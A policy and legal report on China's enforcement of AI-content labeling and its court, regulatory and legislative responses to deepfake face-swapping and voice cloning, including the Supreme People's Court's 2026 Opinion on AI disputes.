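The CAC began with apps, announcing action against a batch of them on 25 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*, 2025). MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that regulators summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down.

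In February 2026 the CAC turned to users. Platforms removed more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content over missing labels, according to Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*. Some cases resembled Lei's. A summary of the CAC's notice in the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) describes accounts that used face-swapping and voice cloning to impersonate athletes, actors, presenters and entrepreneurs. Some accounts sold fake New Year greetings from these people. The CAC also acted against shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Pinduoduo that sold software or lessons for removing AI labels, which Article 10 prohibits.

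The best-known companies to face action belong to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the character app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng had failed to label AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on generative AI and labeling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of those penalties, so it is hard to tell whether they would deter a company of ByteDance's size.

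A smaller case shows more clearly what inspectors look for. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program inside WeChat that offered AI chat and image generation. The program had no visible labels, embedded labels or labels on exported files, and the company had skipped a required security assessment. The CAC ordered the program offline, according to a set of ten enforcement cases it published in September 2026. Six of the ten ended in fines, and all six cited statutes on cybersecurity, data or personal information. The labeling case cited only agency rules and ended without a fine. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with the lower legal rank of agency rules limiting the penalties. Still, losing the product may hurt a small company more than a fine would.

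Platforms also tightened their own controls. TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote) would label unmarked AI-generated posts itself and limit their reach. *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (张, 2026) reports that from 14 June 2026, short-video platforms required users to choose from a set of content labels, including one for AI, when posting. According to CAC figures from July 2026, platforms corrected or added labels 1.275 million times and removed 241,000 videos in about two months, but these figures cover all the content labels, not only the one for AI. The accounts the CAC named had mostly staged sentimental scenes with real people and presented them as true.

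### Whether the labels work

Most of the available numbers come from the state. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that within four months the major AI generators had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and leading social platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. These counts show that companies built the systems, but the share of synthetic content that carries a label is unknown because nobody has counted the content that went unlabeled.

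Xinhua also cites a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which found that users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 percent since the rules took effect. Xinhua doesn't explain how the team measured this. The rise could have other causes, such as better fakes or news about fraud, and it would be less welcome if people also became more doubtful of genuine videos. The team's more concrete finding is that in one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news, tracing those responsible took 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72. This is a single case, and the metadata had presumably survived.

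There is little independent research to check these figures against. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of AI labels in the European Union, found little systematic, independent evidence on how platforms apply them in practice. It examines Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, so it doesn't provide that evidence for Chinese services.

Xinhua's reporters found basic tools for removing AI labels on sale for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services for thousands. Technical experts told them that people had moved from cropping out labels to wiping metadata, converting files repeatedly and reposting across platforms. A clip that one platform flags can go undetected on another with a weaker detector. Labels therefore work best on people who aren't trying to deceive anyone, such as the guesthouse owner in Xinhua's article who posted an AI video of a luxury car and then got calls from old friends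 asking for loans.

Stricter detection can also lead platforms to punish users for their own writing. A user surnamed Tang posted original text that a platform's algorithm classified as unlabeled AI content. The platform hid the text and barred Tang from posting, although Article 6 required only a notice that the text was suspected to be synthetic. In court, the platform argued that its detection method was a technical secret it didn't have to explain. In November, 费 (2026) reported in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* that the Beijing Internet Court had disagreed. The court held that a platform may review content for AI but needs a reasonable basis for punishing a user, and that Tang could not realistically produce drafts of something written on the spot. It ordered the platform to restore the text and delete the violation from its records.

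## What have courts, regulators and legislators done since?

Courts have addressed Lei's subject more directly than the legislature has. On 7 September 2026, eighteen months after his proposal, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) published *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a 24-article opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes. Article 4 deals with "AI换脸拟声" (AI face-swapping and voice imitation), the phrase Lei used in his proposal's title. Over the same period, regulators ran campaigns against AI misuse, and legislators added a clause on AI to an existing statute.

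### How the SPC Opinion came about

On 26 May 2025, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) included Yin's voice case among its "typical cases" for the fifth anniversary of the Civil Code, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). Chinese courts don't follow precedent as American courts do, but typical cases show lower courts how the SPC wants them to decide similar disputes. In June, the SPC released six more cases on personality rights, which include rights over one's name, likeness, voice and reputation. Two of them involved misuse of AI, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025).

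A drafting group for the Opinion also began work in 2025. According to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account in the court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, the group collected the questions judges asked most often about AI, studied decided cases and foreign law, and heard from local courts, industry, scholars and government departments. *The Evolving Relationship* (2026), a page on Susan Finder's blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, says the group did not consult the general public. Finder suspects that the CAC and the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission gave views. Neither account mentions Lei.

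The Opinion is a policy document. The SPC could have issued a judicial interpretation (司法解释), a more formal text, but Finder explains that the court drafts interpretations slowly because it means them to last. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, writes that opinions of this kind create no new law but carry "significant practical authority" over how judges apply existing law. At the launch, SPC vice president Tao Kaiyuan said that China had not yet passed a dedicated AI law, so the court had tried to make full use of current statutes. The Opinion therefore doesn't resolve Lei's complaint about legal rank.

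### Consent for faces and voices

Lei had asked for red lines without saying where they should go, and Article 4 bases them on consent. A person can win a claim over their name or likeness if someone used AI without permission to generate a digital figure recognizable as them, and then used or published it. For voices, it is enough that someone used a person's recordings as training material without consent and produced a synthetic voice recognizable as theirs. The voice rule doesn't mention use or publication, so on its wording, making the clone may already be an infringement.

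Both rules allow exceptions only where the law provides them, so the holiday clips of Lei would probably infringe his rights even if they were labeled.

Article 4 also covers damage to reputation. It applies when someone makes a recognizable fake of a person behave improperly or state falsehoods, and this lowers the public standing of that person "or others". If a deepfake of Lei falsely accused a rival carmaker's boss of faking crash tests, both Lei and the boss could sue.

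Little of this was new to specialists. The Civil Code already protected likeness and voice, and the test for recognizing a voice closely follows the 2024 judgment, which Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) cites as the first of its kind. But judges who have never seen a voice-cloning case now have a rule to apply. At the request of the SPC's judicial committee, which approved the text, the drafters also went beyond what Lei had raised and extended Article 4 to the dead, whose close relatives can sue over an unauthorized digital revival.

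Article 6 is probably compatible with this protection, although it generally allows companies to train models on personal information that is already public. The use must stay within a reasonable scope, and the person must not have expressly refused. If the training has a major effect on someone's rights, the company needs consent as the law requires. A company might be allowed to train a general model on Lei's product launches along with a vast number of other recordings, but it would need his permission to use those launches to build a synthetic version of his voice.

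### What an AI company must do after a complaint

Lei wanted everyone who handles a fake to take responsibility for it. The Opinion applies this idea cautiously to AI companies. Under Article 3, a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute sets a stricter standard. Judges should weigh how autonomous the system is, its risks, the company's precautions and what was technically possible.

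Article 7 sets out a procedure based on the Civil Code's rule for online platforms. Suppose a user types a script into a voice-cloning service and makes a fake Lei abuse his customers. The user is liable for deliberately inducing the harmful output. The service provider becomes liable if Lei notifies it and it doesn't promptly take the necessary measures, such as stopping the output and blocking the prompts that produce it. His notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and his real identity. A similar rule applies when a model defames someone without a user deliberately inducing it.

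Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's research office, defended this approach on practical grounds. She said AI companies can hardly foresee what users will type and can't review every result one by one, according to Lv (2026) in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*. That is a fair description of a general chatbot, but it is less persuasive for an app whose main purpose is to copy voices, since the company knows what its users intend to do.

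The judicial committee seems to have had similar doubts. People's Court Daily quotes it as insisting that companies cannot profit without bearing responsibility. Courts may still use Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service jointly liable, even without a complaint, if it knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing. An app that advertised a ready-made Lei Jun voice would be an obvious candidate for this liability. The drafters dealt with this exception in a commentary, not in a separate article of the Opinion.

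Article 7 resembles Lei's request for better complaint channels and quicker blocking. It does less for the "prevention beforehand" he also wanted, because the company's duty usually starts only after the victim finds and reports the fake.

### Injunctions and damages

Article 8 sets out how courts should use the Civil Code's injunctions, or urgent orders to stop an infringement, in AI cases. MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025) reports that an SPC vice president had already signaled in September 2025 that the court wanted more of them. According to the court's newspaper, the Opinion includes injunctions because victims of face-swapping and "voice theft" struggle to gather evidence, lack places to complain, and face high legal costs.

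Si gave the example of a woman who seeks an injunction because someone has swapped her face into a fabricated sexual rumor. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that the court can direct the order at the user who posted the material, and also at the platform or the AI service. An order against the platform or service matters more for a case like Lei's, because he didn't know who was making the clips but would have known which platforms carried them.

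This is close to the "blocking midway" in his proposal, provided that judges act quickly.

The Opinion also supports punitive damages for consumers when a seller uses AI to fake a celebrity's endorsement and the deception amounts to fraud. Under the consumer protection law, these damages are normally three times the price, so someone who paid 200 yuan for herbal tea because of an actor's faked recommendation could claim 600 yuan on top of a refund. The actor would have to bring a separate claim under Article 4. This part of the Opinion addresses Midea executive Zhong Zheng's concern about elderly buyers more directly than it addresses Lei's proposal.

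### Evidence and crime

Lei had asked for better rules of evidence in infringement cases, and Article 17 partly meets that request. Judges must guide the parties to prove the disputed facts fully and in good time. On technical questions, they must draw on lay assessors, forensic examiners, expert assistants and the court's own technical investigators. This could help a victim who does not know how to prove that a recording is synthetic.

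It doesn't change who has to prove what, though the court did shift part of the burden of proof in copyright cases. An author who sues an AI developer need only show initial facts, such as that the system generated the material and that the material is substantially similar to the author's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs. Li Jian, who heads the SPC's intellectual property division, explained that outsiders can't obtain such evidence. Victims of voice cloning often can't obtain it either, but the rule, as China Youth Daily describes it, applies only to copyright. Under the default rule Zhao explains, the victim in a deepfake case must normally prove fault. Claims under the Personal Information Protection Law remain an exception.

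Article 20, on crime, was added late because the judicial committee wanted a firmer statement that courts will punish people who commit crimes with AI. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) lists offenses including fraud, insult, defamation and the violation of personal information, all of which already existed. Finder points out that the article creates no new crime and refers to cases where legislation already allows punishment. It doesn't raise any sentence either, so Lei's request for heavier punishment remains unmet. The Opinion also tells judges to be careful with criminal charges over innovative conduct in AI research and applications.

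### Campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC works mainly through campaigns, in which it sets targets and platforms remove accounts and content over several months. It opened a campaign against AI misuse at the end of April 2025, and the first targets included products that clone a person's face or voice without consent. Although the campaign followed Lei's proposal, the CAC had already put AI misuse on its list of campaigns for the year in February, before he spoke.

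Regulators ran another campaign in 2026. On 2 September Xinhua reported that they had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. Platforms including Douyin, Weibo and Bilibili had expanded the databases they use to recognize manipulated faces and cloned voices. That expansion is roughly what Lei meant when he asked platforms to put more money and staff into detection.

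The totals are a poor measure of his problem, because impersonation was only one of four targets, along with false information, violent or vulgar material, and content that harms minors. The CAC didn't publish a separate figure for impersonation, so the 5.61 million items could include many cloned voices or very few. The totals also don't show how many fakes remained online, how long each had circulated before its removal, or whether anyone told the people imitated.

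The figures are also hard to add up. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC reported in July that the campaign's first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Both numbers are higher than their nearest equivalents from September, so the two announcements must cover different periods or count different things, and cannot be read as a running total.

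### New clauses and new rules

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026 with an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This puts AI governance in a statute, as Lei wanted, but only in very general terms. The article doesn't mention faces or voices, and it gives victims no grounds to sue.

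Agencies went further on ethics. In spring 2026, according to Merits & Tree, the industry ministry and nine other departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review, and the national committee on cybersecurity standards published ethical guidelines for AI applications. Lei's proposal had asked for a shared set of AI ethics in a single line, so almost any ethics document would resemble what he requested.

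Two other sets of rules concern artificial people. New measures on livestream shopping, which Merits & Tree reported in January 2026, bring digital-human hosts and other AI-generated content under supervision. They are relevant to Lei's proposal when a digital host has a real person's face. In April, the CAC and four other agencies published interim measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect in July. These regulate services that simulate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user, such as companion chatbots. Most such characters don't imitate a particular person, so these measures overlap little with Lei's proposal.

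A draft law on preventing cybercrime went out for public comment in January 2026. It shows that lawmakers are still willing to write a special law for one kind of online harm, as they did for telecom fraud. None of the measures in force increases the sentence for an existing crime when the offender uses AI.

### The AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft of a comprehensive AI law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee. The State Council dropped that item from its 2025 plan, which appeared two months after Lei's proposal, and instead promised more generally to advance legislation for the healthy development of AI.

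The idea of an AI law has since regained support. The outline of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better laws and regulations on AI, and for rules on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, called for faster progress on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Tao's remark in September confirmed that there was still no such law.

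Even if China finishes a comprehensive AI law, it might not give Lei what he requested, because it could cover faces and voices in a strong chapter or in only one sentence.

There is no public reply to Lei's suggestion. According to the official count, every suggestion from 2025 received an answer. If that is right, some department wrote to him by that autumn, and its letter would show whether officials thought a special law was necessary, premature or redundant. None of the five suggestions Lei made in March 2026 were about deepfakes.

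### A special law or the courts

Chinese officials and lawyers disagree about how much new legislation AI needs and how soon. Li Jian favors a cautious, case-by-case approach, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes*. The Opinion takes this approach and leaves out two questions on which views differed widely: whether AI output can have copyright, and whether companies may train models on other people's works without permission. The drafters plan to guide judges through reference cases until a consensus forms. A court can correct a poor reference case within months, much faster than a statute can be amended.

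Three lawyers at Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周, also see less of a gap than Lei did. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, their April 2026 survey of the rules, they concluded that the regulatory system had basically taken shape. They describe basic statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information at the top, with agency rules for particular uses below. Lei had called much the same arrangement scattered. A person who discovers a fake of themselves probably can't work through such a list of rules the way a company with a compliance department can.

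The court's own statements lend some support to the case for a statute. Zhou Jiahai, head of the SPC's research office, told reporters in March 2026 that deepfakes were increasingly used to insult and defame people. People's Court Daily adds that in such cases the facts are hard to establish, the chain of responsibility is long, and the legal boundaries are unclear. Lei had made similar complaints a year earlier. An opinion can guide how judges interpret existing law, but it can't set new fines, lengthen sentences or reverse the burden of proof where a statute has placed it on the victim.

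The argument for waiting is also weaker for face-swapping than for AI in general. The SPC did not address issues on which it found no consensus, but it wrote a fairly strict rule on cloned faces and voices. Lawmakers who wanted a narrow statute could start from Article 4. Opponents can reply that a special law would add little to civil claims if judges already agree on consent. They can also argue that its supporters should first explain which new penalties they want and for whom.
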